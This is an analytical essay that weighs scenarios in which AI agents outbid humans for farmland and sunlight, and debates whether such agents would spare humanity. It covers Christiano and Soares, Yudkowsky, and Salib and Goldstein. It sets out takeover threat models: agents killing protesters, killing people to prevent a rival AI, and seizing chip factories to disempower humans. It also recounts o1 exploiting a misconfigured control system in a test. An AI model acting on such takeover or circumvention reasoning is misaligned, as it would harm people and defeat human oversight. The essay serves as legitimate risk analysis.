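Local effects could force many people to move, but they leave other places habitable unless the agents' sites cover nearly everything. Such effects therefore fit the outcome in which humans survive on a shrinking share of the Earth. A by-product can threaten people everywhere at once only if it changes something they all share, such as the temperature, the air or the sunlight.

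Growing industry would probably affect the air first, because carbon dioxide spreads around the world wherever it comes from. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, only about 2 per cent of emissions from electricity. But agents that kept expanding on fossil fuels could cause dangerous warming with a small fraction of the energy use in the table above.

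The agents would threaten the Earth's supply of sunlight only if they built on a huge scale in space. If their collectors blocked 1 per cent of the light on its way to the Earth, the planet would absorb about 2.4 watts per square metre less and would eventually cool by about 1.9 K, assuming 0.8 K of cooling for each watt per square metre. Collectors close to the Earth would need an area of about 1.3 million square kilometres to block that much, and the light they caught would carry about 85 times as much power as humanity uses today. Collectors that surrounded the Sun and blocked most of its light would freeze the Earth, even if the agents took no farmland.

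## How humans could be priced out without anyone intending it

AI agents could come to use most of the Earth's farmland by renting or buying it at prices that farmers can't match. People would then go hungry because they couldn't afford food, without anyone having to break a law or wish them harm.

### Solar panels instead of crops

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Critch and the mathematician Tsimerman, describes how humans could be priced out without anyone intending it. The paper gives several stories of how AI might lead to "omnicide", the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities, not forecasts. In the story it calls "unintentional omnicide", nobody has the goal of killing humans.

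The story begins in 2026, when language models handle business correspondence in many industries. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. They are patient and good at listening, so many people come to think of them as friends. More and more places give certain robots the same legal rights as humans. AI systems advise politicians at first, and later some countries let them hold office. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to their makers. They soon do almost all paid work and become most of the world's consumers and voters.

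In one region after another, farming then earns less than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food supplies shrink, and pollution that doesn't affect machines gets worse in some places. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years after the world gives up farming.

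The killing of the violent protesters is deliberate, so the story is not entirely free of intent. But people start fighting only after they have begun to run out of food, and hunger and other side effects of the machine economy kill most of them. The dates matter less than the assumptions, of which there are at least eight:

1. Robots can do nearly every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive.
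2. Robots keep their earnings, so most of the money doesn't go to human owners.
3. They spend it mainly on things that machines use. (The story doesn't explain why the promised charity fails to feed people.)
4. Robots can vote, and they outnumber human voters.
5. Machines want so much power that they bid for farmland almost everywhere, although deserts are cheaper.
6. The people who own farmland sell or lease nearly all of it.
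7. Governments neither protect enough farmland nor give people enough money for food.
8. All this happens before people can reverse it.

Two of the assumptions concern legal rights for robots. If robots remained property, their owners would receive the earnings, and whether other people ate would depend on how widely the owners shared them. The assumption about deserts is also a large one, because electricity use would have to double about ten times to fill even a tenth of the world's farmland.

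### What one hectare earns

An owner who wants as much money as possible will rent a field to the highest bidder. In Illinois, which has some of the world's best farmland, the highest bidder may no longer be a farmer. Average cropland there rents for $261 an acre, according to Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026). Worrell, Tsay and Schnitkey's *Rents and Prices Outlook* (2026) reports an average of $384 for the best land, based on a survey of farm managers and appraisers.

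The same survey asked about new solar and wind leases. AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026) reports that 62.5 per cent of those who answered gave a rate of $1,000 to $1,999 an acre, and the others gave higher ones. A hectare is about 2.47 acres, so one hectare would earn roughly this much in a year:

| Use of the hectare | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Rent from a farmer, average land | 645 |
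| Rent from a farmer, best land | 950 |
| Value of the whole corn crop | 2,360 |
| Rent from a solar or wind developer, most common range | 2,470 to 4,940 |

The crop's value assumes a typical Illinois yield of about 210 bushels an acre and the $4.54 a bushel that survey respondents expected. On these figures, a farmer who got seed, fuel and fertiliser free still couldn't match the developers' lowest offer. The lease rates are rough, however. The percentages suggest that only 16 people answered the question. The survey also didn't separate solar from wind, and farmers can still plant crops between wind turbines.

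Illinois is still mostly farmland, partly because developers can't use a field without a connection to the electricity grid. According to another report in AgriNews (2026), several solar companies were trying to start projects in the west of the state, but none had broken ground this year, and developers complained about grid capacity. Many American counties also restrict solar farms, and some owners would rather farm than take the extra money. Farmers made 55 per cent of the land purchases in the survey.

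A mild form of pricing out already affects farmers who rent land from others. AgriNews notes that farmers who lease out their own land for green energy have more money to rent other fields, which will probably push up rents for everyone else.

If panels covered much more farmland, food would become scarcer and more expensive, so farmers could afford higher rents. Suppose a developer offers $3,700 for the hectare, about the middle of the common range. If a farmer paying average rent just breaks even, growing the corn costs about $1,700 before rent. To match the developer's offer, the farmer would need to sell the crop for $5,400, or about $10.40 a bushel, which is 2.3 times the expected price.

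Most people could afford that. The hectare's corn contains about 48 million kilocalories, enough to give 48 people about 2,740 a day for a year. If they split the $5,400, each would pay about $113 a year. People can't live well on corn alone, and most land yields far less than Illinois land does, but solar rents would clearly have to rise a lot from their present level before anyone with a modest income starved.

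People could be priced out if electricity became much more valuable or they became much poorer. A typical solar farm produces 970,000 kilowatt-hours per hectare each year, worth $38,800 at 4 cents each, so a developer who pays $3,700 in rent has $35,100 left for equipment, upkeep and profit. If AI agents were willing to pay 20 cents, the electricity would be worth $194,000, and the developer could offer up to $158,900 in rent and still have $35,100 left. To match that rent, each of the 48 people would have to pay about $3,300 a year for corn, which is more than billions of people live on today. Developers would bid that much only if they had run out of cheaper land.

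The same hectare could power about 110 agents that draw one kilowatt each. If land became that scarce, its use would depend on whether 110 agents could pay more for it than 48 people could.

### Why trade does not guarantee a living

One reply is that people could always work for the agents, even if the agents were better at everything. Economists base this on comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain when each does the work for which it gives up least. Suppose an agent and a person can each spend an hour on research or on repairing server racks:

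| | Research results per hour | Racks repaired per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The agent gives up 10 research results for every rack it repairs, and the person gives up only one. If the agent gives the person 5 results for each rack the person repairs, the agent is better off by 5 results and the person by 4. Even if the agent were a thousand times more capable, some exchange rate would still benefit both, unless the agent was better by exactly the same factor at both jobs.

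This guarantees that the person earns more by trading than by working alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the wage will buy a meal. The agent will never pay more than 10 results per rack, so the person can earn at most 80 in an eight-hour day. Using the Illinois figures, the land that feeds one person could power 2.3 agents, which would produce about 5,500 results in a day. If land and power were scarce and chips were plentiful, agents might bid most of that output for the land, and the person's food would then cost far more than 80 results. If chips were scarce and land was plentiful, the land would rent for very little, and 80 results might buy plenty of food.

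The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein draw the same distinction in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They point out that people need energy to live but do not need computer chips, so an AI short of chips could hire people and pay them in energy. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein expect more capable AIs to be less likely to run short of energy, since they might invent working fusion reactors. This is possible, but such AIs would presumably also get better at making chips, and more chips would need more power.

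Past machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work, leaving few such tasks to move on to. If an AI can do the same job for ten cents an hour, no employer who cares only about cost will pay a person more than that.

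*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) puts the question into a standard economic model. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily employers can replace human labour with AI labour. In a model of this kind,

human earnings ÷ AI earnings = a constant × (human labour ÷ AI labour)^ρ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is 2, then ρ is ½, and a hundredfold increase in AI labour cuts the ratio of human to AI earnings to a tenth of what it was. If σ is below 1, people and AIs need each other's work, and human wages may rise as AI labour grows. But the model's inputs are labour and capital, with no separate term for land, so it can't show whether a wage would cover the price of food.

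Rising wages would not rule out displacement either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. People in such an economy might take several years of rising wages as evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Horses, cows and ants

Something similar happened to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. A horse could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1910, and in principle it still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work. But tractors, cars and lorries had pushed the value of that work below the cost of feed and stabling. At the peak, roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers later used much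 of that land to feed people.

Owners bought machines, stopped breeding horses and sold many for slaughter. The country has several million horses again, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. The history shows that a group can remain able to work even when its work is worth less than its upkeep costs. But horses owned nothing and couldn't vote or ask for a share of what the tractors produced, so their history is a better guide to what happens to people without property or power than to people in general.

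Cattle did much better in numbers, because nobody has yet invented a cheaper substitute for beef and milk that most people like as well. The world has about 1.5 billion of them. Being useful has done little for each animal, though. Farmers usually slaughter a dairy cow at about five years old, although she could live to 20. Usefulness would also stop protecting the cattle population if people switched to substitutes. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost their economic influence to cattle on an industrial farm, which rely on systems they neither understand nor control.

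Grace (2023), who also co-wrote AI Impacts' version of the species comparison, thinks ants could do useful work for humans, such as cleaning pipes, driving away other insects or finding leaks inside walls. She is responding to people who say that AI won't trade with humans for the same reason that humans don't trade with ants, which seem to have nothing to sell. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar. For $5 a day, the colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

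In her view, people don't make this bargain because they can't explain it to the ants, who might not remember it anyway. If ants could understand even a simple message, such as that leaving a kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

Grace accepts that the comparison is less favourable to humans in another way, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. Humans might still be able to sell their cooperation, for example by agreeing to move out of the way. That cooperation is worth paying for only while people have a right to stay or can make removing them expensive.

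People could have something to sell and still be priced out if it was worth less than the land they need to live on. An ant colony could support itself on a tiny part of a cleaning budget, but a person needs land that could run two or more AI agents.

### Owners, taxes and farmland law

Rising land prices benefit landowners. According to USDA's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026), the average value of American cropland rose from $3,350 an acre in 2012 to $6,020 in 2026, not adjusted for inflation. In Purdue University's *2026 Farmland and Cash Rent Outlook*, people in Indiana's land market said that demand from solar projects and data centres had helped to keep prices up. The owner of the Illinois hectare could also benefit by leasing it for $3,700 a year and buying corn grown elsewhere.

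Anyone who owns enough land to feed themselves is safe from being priced out, because they can refuse every offer and grow their own food. In principle, the world has enough land for everyone to do this. Divided equally, its farmland would give each person almost 0.6 hectares, though about two-thirds of it is pasture. In practice, most people own no farmland, and an office worker who loses their salary can't buy food with the higher rents that landowners receive.

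Owners can also lose their land through a series of voluntary sales. Worrell and colleagues asked why people in Illinois were selling farms in 2026. The need for cash accounted for 20 per cent of the answers, and estate planning for 31 per cent. Neither reason has much to do with AI, but more people would need cash if they had no wages, and AI agents don't die, so they wouldn't have to sell land to divide an estate. Land could move steadily from people to agents even if every seller got a fair price.

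Governments can protect people who own nothing. If a government taxed half the $3,700 rent on the solar hectare, the money would buy basic calories for 16 people, even at the corn price in the earlier example. Governments can also supply food directly, as India does with free grain for about 800 million people, or use zoning to protect farmland. China has set a national minimum of 120 million hectares of arable land, and Italy restricted ground-mounted solar panels on farmland in 2024. A firm limit could protect the food supply no matter how much developers offered for the land.

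Between two and three million people died in the 1943 famine in Bengal, India. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply that year was not exceptionally low. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of rural labourers, who could no longer buy enough. Other scholars think the shortage was worse than Sen believed. Sen also argued that no functioning democracy has had a major famine, because its leaders have to face voters and a free press. If he was right, people with no land and no wages might still eat as long as they kept their political power.

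### How people might lose both

Kulveit and colleagues give the best-known account of how people could lose their property and political power without any AI system planning it. They argue that today's economies and governments serve people both because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because institutions can't function without human work. Most people don't notice the second reason because every society so far has depended on human work.

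Workers receive about 60 per cent of national income in the United States, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of that income. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that didn't, so competition could bring this about even if few managers wanted it.

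They distinguish two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably on investments or state payments as their share of the economy shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich. This could happen if, for example, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food might then be expensive while entertainment is almost free, because thinking would be cheap.

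*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met, which would mostly be a job for governments.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing that job. A state that taxes wages has a reason to keep its people educated and productive, but a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to. It would also need fewer human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Paying everyone an income could make the problem worse in one respect, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

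They compare this with countries that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. The comparison supports more than one outcome. Kuwait and Qatar pay their citizens generously while giving them limited political power. In Equatorial Guinea, a small elite has kept much of the oil money and many people remain poor. People who lose influence therefore do not necessarily go hungry, but they become dependent on whoever controls the money.

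In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that accounts like this leave out how people would respond. He objects that every feedback loop in the paper makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to act on what they believe AI will do, much as customers who think a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing work could start mass movements long before machines replaced most workers, and these could slow AI down, reverse its spread or send different countries in different directions.

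Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that AI could help governments to prevent protests. This explains why resistance might fail late in the process, when people have already lost much of their power, but it is less convincing for the early years, when a strike could still shut down a port or a power station. Jedlička's criticism applies even more to Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which people seem to do little until food runs short. His criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but he doesn't claim that the conflict would end well for humans.

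### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose keeping peace between humans and AI systems by letting the systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Under present law an AI system is property, so its owner can switch it off or keep whatever it earns. A misaligned AI would therefore have little to lose by attacking, and people who expected an attack would want to strike first.

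They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Contracts make many small trades possible, such as computing power in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Because each trade is small, a court can enforce it, but no court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity.

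This result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, the total never exceeds

3 ÷ d

When d is 0.1 per cent, the limit is 3,000, and no number of trades makes peace worth more than a successful attack. Peace can be worth more only if d is below 0.06 per cent. An agent that trades daily could discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades monthly could discount it by only about 0.7 per cent a year.

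Trade does not guarantee peace, even between patient agents, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate. They accept that rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it had nothing to fear or gain from humans. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are that powerful, they write, humans are dead whether or not they grant those rights.

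Salib and Goldstein's proposal makes seizing land less attractive to agents, but it also makes buying land easier for them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots can outbid people for farmland because the law lets them keep what they earn. Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this problem, saying that trade in resources lasts only until each resource has gone to whoever values it most, and that people would then need valuable work to offer. People who had sold their farmland might have no such work, leaving them with neither land nor wages.

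A country could give AI agents some of these rights without letting them buy everything. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight, and they take no firm position on letting them vote. Many countries already restrict foreign ownership of farmland but let foreigners own shares and sign contracts. A similar rule for AI agents would let them buy chips and electricity but reserve farmland for human owners, as long as people still had enough power to enforce it.

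## What it would cost AI agents to leave humans room

If agents became strong enough to ignore farmland laws and taxes, people would have to hope that premise 5 was false and that the agents would accept whatever they lost by leaving humans enough to live on.

The inequality behind premise 5 gave the condition for taking what humans live on. Turned around, it gives the condition for leaving humans alone:

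W + T + F > C

As before, W is the worth of human survival to the agents, T is their gain from trade, F is their loss in a fight and C is what they could do with the humans' share. This version leaves out two possible costs of sparing people. The agents might have to grow more slowly to keep the Earth liveable, which would cost them D. They would also run a risk, R, that people would use their freedom to build something dangerous to them. The fuller condition is

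W + T + F > C + D + R

People who expect humans to survive often argue that the right-hand side is tiny, so almost anything on the left would outweigh it.

### One part in a billion

The best-known estimate of what AI agents would give up by leaving humans room comes from a comment on Soares's 2023 blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?* The post explained why an AI that was truly indifferent to life on Earth would destroy it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, replied that Soares should have used numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. If he is right, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough to save them.

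Christiano estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thought most human societies would willingly spend far more on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

The share agents would give up depends on how much they already control. The table below uses the farmland total given earlier and two figures from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He says the Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light and a human body runs on 100 watts.

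| What the agents could use | What they leave for humans | Share given up |
|---|---|---|
| All the Earth's land | Half of today's farmland | 1 in 6 |
| All the Sun's light | The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1 in 2 billion |
| All the Sun's light | Enough energy to run 8 billion human bodies | 1 in 500 trillion |

Christiano's range applies to an AI that can use at least the whole Sun. Agents that had not left the Earth would have to give up a share of their resources hundreds of millions of times larger to leave humans room, and they would not do so if they cared only slightly about humans. The competition for land would therefore be most dangerous after the agents had filled the deserts and before they had moved most of their industry into space.

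### An agent that can take both

Soares had already considered the objection that an AI could mine asteroids and leave the Earth alone. He answered, as he and Benson-Tilsen had earlier answered Tipler, that an indifferent agent can take both. For such an agent W is zero, and if people also have nothing to offer and no way to resist, even a trillionth is worth taking.

The agent could also kill everyone without touching the Earth, by surrounding the Sun with collectors or taking it apart. *On Eating the Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the Sun is an attractive target because it is only eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years.

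Soares expects the Earth would then freeze. It might stay warmer than he suggests if the collectors were inside the Earth's orbit, because they would eventually give off most of the energy as infrared radiation, and some of it would reach us. But crops can't grow on infrared light alone, so people would starve anyway.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply to people who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the agents to Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion. If the agents left a gap in their solar collectors so that sunlight could reach the Earth, they would give up the same fraction of their sunlight as $77 is of Arnault's fortune. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't necessarily give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. Arnault also wouldn't pay the stranger $77 for a cookie that he could buy for less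 elsewhere.

Yudkowsky argues that although billionaires give money away, any particular $77 gift is unlikely. Even if Arnault gave away his entire fortune in random $77 gifts, he would make only about two billion of them, and there are far more things he could spend $77 on. A reader of the essay's LessWrong copy, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, agreed that superintelligences that didn't care about people would not leave them any sunlight.

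Yudkowsky also asks why the solar system would need to be large if the agents did care about people, since keeping everyone's body running would take only 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The table suggests that an agent limited to the Earth would have to care a great deal about people to give up a sixth of the land, while an agent with the whole Sun would need to give them only about half a billionth of the weight it gave everything else. The Sun's size could therefore save people if the agents cared even slightly, but not if they were completely indifferent.

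### The cost of growing slowly

Christiano thought that agents were more likely to ruin the human habitat by growing as fast as possible than by burning plants for fuel or surrounding the Sun. Pollution and heat from their industry could wreck the climate first and kill many people as a by-product. He guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the agents by about a month. He added that the delay would be only hours or days if Yudkowsky and Soares were right about AI progress.

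An agent with no rivals would lose very little by waiting a month. If it expected to use the resources of space for ten billion years and valued each month equally, the delay would reduce the total value it got from them by about one part in 120 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

The delay matters far more if the agents are competing. Suppose two equal groups of agents each double their industry every month. If one waits a month to protect the climate, its industry will be half the size of the other's for as long as both keep doubling. The delay would set the agents as a whole back very little, but it could make the group that waited lose a war. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares disagreed, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage too quickly for long fights over resources.

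A large population of agents could therefore be more dangerous to people than one agent with the same slight concern for them. The agents could avoid this danger by agreeing to slow down, as countries sometimes agree on fishing quotas, but each would need to check that the others were keeping the agreement.

Christiano thought two other reasons were more likely than plain indifference to lead to human extinction. A relatively weak AI might kill many people during a takeover because it had no other reliable way to stop them from resisting. Shulman, as described earlier, argued that a weaker agent has less reason to start a fight. Both could be right, since a weak agent that did attack would have fewer gentle ways to win. An AI might also have a specific reason not to spare people, such as disliking them, being very impatient, or wanting to turn the Earth specifically into a data centre. Dislike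 would make W negative, and it would then not help that sparing people takes few resources.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. Another commenter at first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent. These are personal guesses that assume a takeover has happened.

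### Whether slight care is easier than full alignment

Soares answers that making a highly capable AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He cites the "fragility of value", the idea that human values have many parts and that a goal missing one of them could lead to a terrible future. On this view, most of the difficulty is in getting the AI to care about what is actually good for people, because strengthening that concern is comparatively easy.

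Christiano expects preferences to form in messier ways and sees many routes by which an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could accept a probability as low as 50 per cent that it would, but not 10 per cent. The Hugging Face incident gives his view only limited support. Some of the agents avoided needless damage, but their concern rarely stopped them from joining the attack. They also thought they had something to lose by holding back, whereas Christiano is describing agents that would lose almost nothing by sparing people.

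Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expects it to build a version of them that it likes better, and he counts that as killing us. Similarly, he suggests, people who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) develop this argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the online companion to their book. They imagine an AI that values symmetry, defined so oddly that humans score very well. Even this AI would have no reason to keep today's people alive. It could clone the most symmetrical person, breed still better ones and store them all using as few resources as possible. Farmers have done much the same with chickens, because hens are still the most efficient way to make eggs. They keep many hens in miserable conditions,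 and have bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Conditions improve when some people care about the chickens themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to a plan by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity.

The example is a good reply to the hope that an AI will keep people as a source of something else it wants, but it is less convincing against the hope that an AI will care about particular people. A dog breeder may replace a dog with a better one, but an owner who loves a dog wants to keep that dog. An AI could also have a rule against harming anyone who already exists, even if it would never have chosen to create them. Training on human writing might produce any of these attitudes, and nobody knows which would last in a much more capable system.

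Christiano also mentions some stranger reasons for an AI to be kind. For example, a human civilisation that had kept control of its future could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward the ones that treated people well. An AI would then have to consider that it might be in such a test. If it put the chance at one in a million and valued the reward at a thousandth of everything it could otherwise get, the expected gain would be a billionth of that total, about twice what it would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

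Soares finds such arguments fairly implausible, though he thinks an AI might store copies of people's brains and sell them to aliens. When leaving humans room takes so few resources, equally speculative reasons to kill people matter just as much, such as the possibility that someone might reward the AI for being ruthless. We have no good way to add up these possibilities, so they are a poor basis for confidence in either outcome.

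### The fear of another superintelligence

Soares also has a reason for expecting an AI to kill people deliberately, rather than as a by-product of using land or energy. Humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for an AI than watching them all or protecting its industry against whatever they built next.

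Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter thought that several superintelligent police for every person would use little energy compared with the energy in people's food.

Agents that had not left the Earth could need considerable energy to leave humans room. If each guard drew one kilowatt, one guard per person would take 8 terawatts, or about 40 per cent of all the energy humanity now uses. For agents that could use the whole Sun, 8 terawatts would be about one part in 50 trillion of its output.

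The agents wouldn't need to guard everyone, though. To build a rival, people would need advanced chips. Only a few companies can make these, and their factories are large and hard to hide. Agents could seize those factories and leave the farms alone, so people could go on living but would have little chance of regaining control. Fear of a rival is therefore a strong reason for agents to disempower people but a weaker reason to kill them.

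Early agents would be the most vulnerable to people, but also to the damage from a fight, which could destroy the power stations and chip factories they relied on. As the agents grew stronger, R and F would both shrink. If people were also no longer useful by then, their survival would depend mainly on whether W was greater than C and D.

### Whether people would be worth keeping

Being useful to AI agents is unlikely to protect people indefinitely. Soares expects that a sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter in human bodies into better trading partners, or into machines that work without pay. Human labour would then be worth no more to the agents than a horse's labour is to a farmer with a tractor.

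People might still be worth studying because they are the only species known to have built AI, and an agent that expected to meet other civilisations might want to understand how such a species behaves. But it could learn a great deal from records, brain scans or a few thousand living people, so curiosity is a much weaker reason to keep all eight billion.

People are somewhat better protected if an agent is unsure whether it will need them. It has a reason to wait as long as keeping them alive takes few resources, because it can still kill them later but couldn't easily bring them back. This wouldn't protect people for good, because the agent might eventually learn all it wanted to know.

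### Noah Smith's case for coexistence

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks superintelligent AI would probably live peacefully alongside people. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he admitted that predicting its behaviour was like ants five million years ago guessing what humans would do to their anthills, but said he was not very afraid.

Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes Smith's main argument at length. He argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could reach a "bliss point", where more resources would add nothing, and would then have no use for endless water, energy or land. Economists often assume that people have no such point, because having more of something can always make them a little better off. Smith suggests giving fairly smart AIs the ability to rewrite their goals so that each can turn itself into a "harmless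 stoner".

Smith sees something similar in people, who buy fewer extra goods and more services as they get richer. France has about twice as much forest as in the mid-nineteenth century, which is some evidence for this. But rich countries import much of what they use, and the world as a whole still extracts more material each decade.

An agent might also refuse to rewrite its goals, because it would judge the change by the goals it already had. Even a contented agent might want spare power stations and strong defences to make sure it stayed content, much as Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

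Yudkowsky's essay gives further reasons to doubt that every AI would be so easily satisfied. He writes that if an OpenAI model escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might itself build hard-working ones, because having them do the work would take the least effort. And if training gives an AI a hundred desires, only one of them needs to be unlimited for the AI to want all the sunlight.

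Yudkowsky's evidence is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and set the copy to print the secret data it was looking for. Yudkowsky argues that companies which train AIs on harder problems will also train them to be this persistent. The example shows persistence, but o1 was trying to finish a limited task, and nothing in the test suggests it would have sought more computers or power once it had the data.

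Smith also recommends developing outer space faster, so that AIs and people compete less for the same resources. Like Stock, he thinks space suits machines better than people, and he notes that Musk and Jeff Bezos are already trying to put data centres there. Moving to space could help most during the dangerous middle period, when the agents would otherwise run out of desert. But agents would still need industry on Earth to get started, and they might do a lot of damage in their hurry to leave. If they went on to surround the Sun, the move would only have delayed the problem.

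In February 2026 Smith changed his mind about a different risk. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) wrote that humanity now had little control over its future. When readers asked why he had become so gloomy, he answered in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, which appeared on Noahpinion and was republished by Asia Times.

He still expected coexistence with superintelligence. Like Soares, he argued that an AI would need a fully automated supply chain before it could do without people. He thought such an advanced AI would see peaceful cooperation as a better long-term strategy than genocide, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. But he also compared such a takeover to what European settlers did to Native Americans. That comparison counts against his argument, because the settlers came from the richer societies.

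He had become more worried about AI agents that write and run software. If AI wrote all the software for farm machinery and it failed, there might be too few human programmers left to repair it before people starved, though he thought another company's AI could probably fix it. He was most afraid that a person would use an AI to design and release deadly viruses.

Smith gave rough estimates of the risk from AI in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira. According to Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith still put the risk of extinction from superintelligence at around 0.1 per cent, because it would have "so little reason to kill us". He put the risk that more obedient agents would lead to extinction or the collapse of civilisation at about 10 per cent, mainly because people might misuse them. He reached the 10 per cent figure partly by arguing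 with chatbots, whose first estimates were about 1.5 per cent.

The revision does not change Smith's view of premise 5. His low figure for superintelligence is also a better answer to the fear of deliberate killing than to the by-product argument, because agents could wreck the climate by growing too fast without having any reason to kill anyone.

### AI survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne take a broader approach in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Each of their four "survival stories" is a way for one of these premises to be false:

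- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems do not destroy humanity, because doing so would not promote their goals.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance for each, it would be about 41 per cent.

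The alignment story, the one that bears on premise 5, covers both an AI that loves people and an AI that merely finds that harming them isn't worth the trouble. But Cappelen and his co-authors count it as destruction if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own future. By that definition, agents that left the Earth its sunlight but ran everything on it would still have destroyed humanity. The agents would have to give up more to preserve people's freedom than to keep people alive, because free people could choose to build a rival AI.

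Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the paper's four objections to the alignment story are too weak. The first objection is that companies will build AI workers to serve some people's interests over others', which will lead to conflict with humans. Svarc answers that nation-states also favour some people and often come into conflict, but we would want to know how this could destroy humanity before concluding that it would. The comparison is imperfect because states are made up of people and depend on them, while advanced AI agents might do neither.

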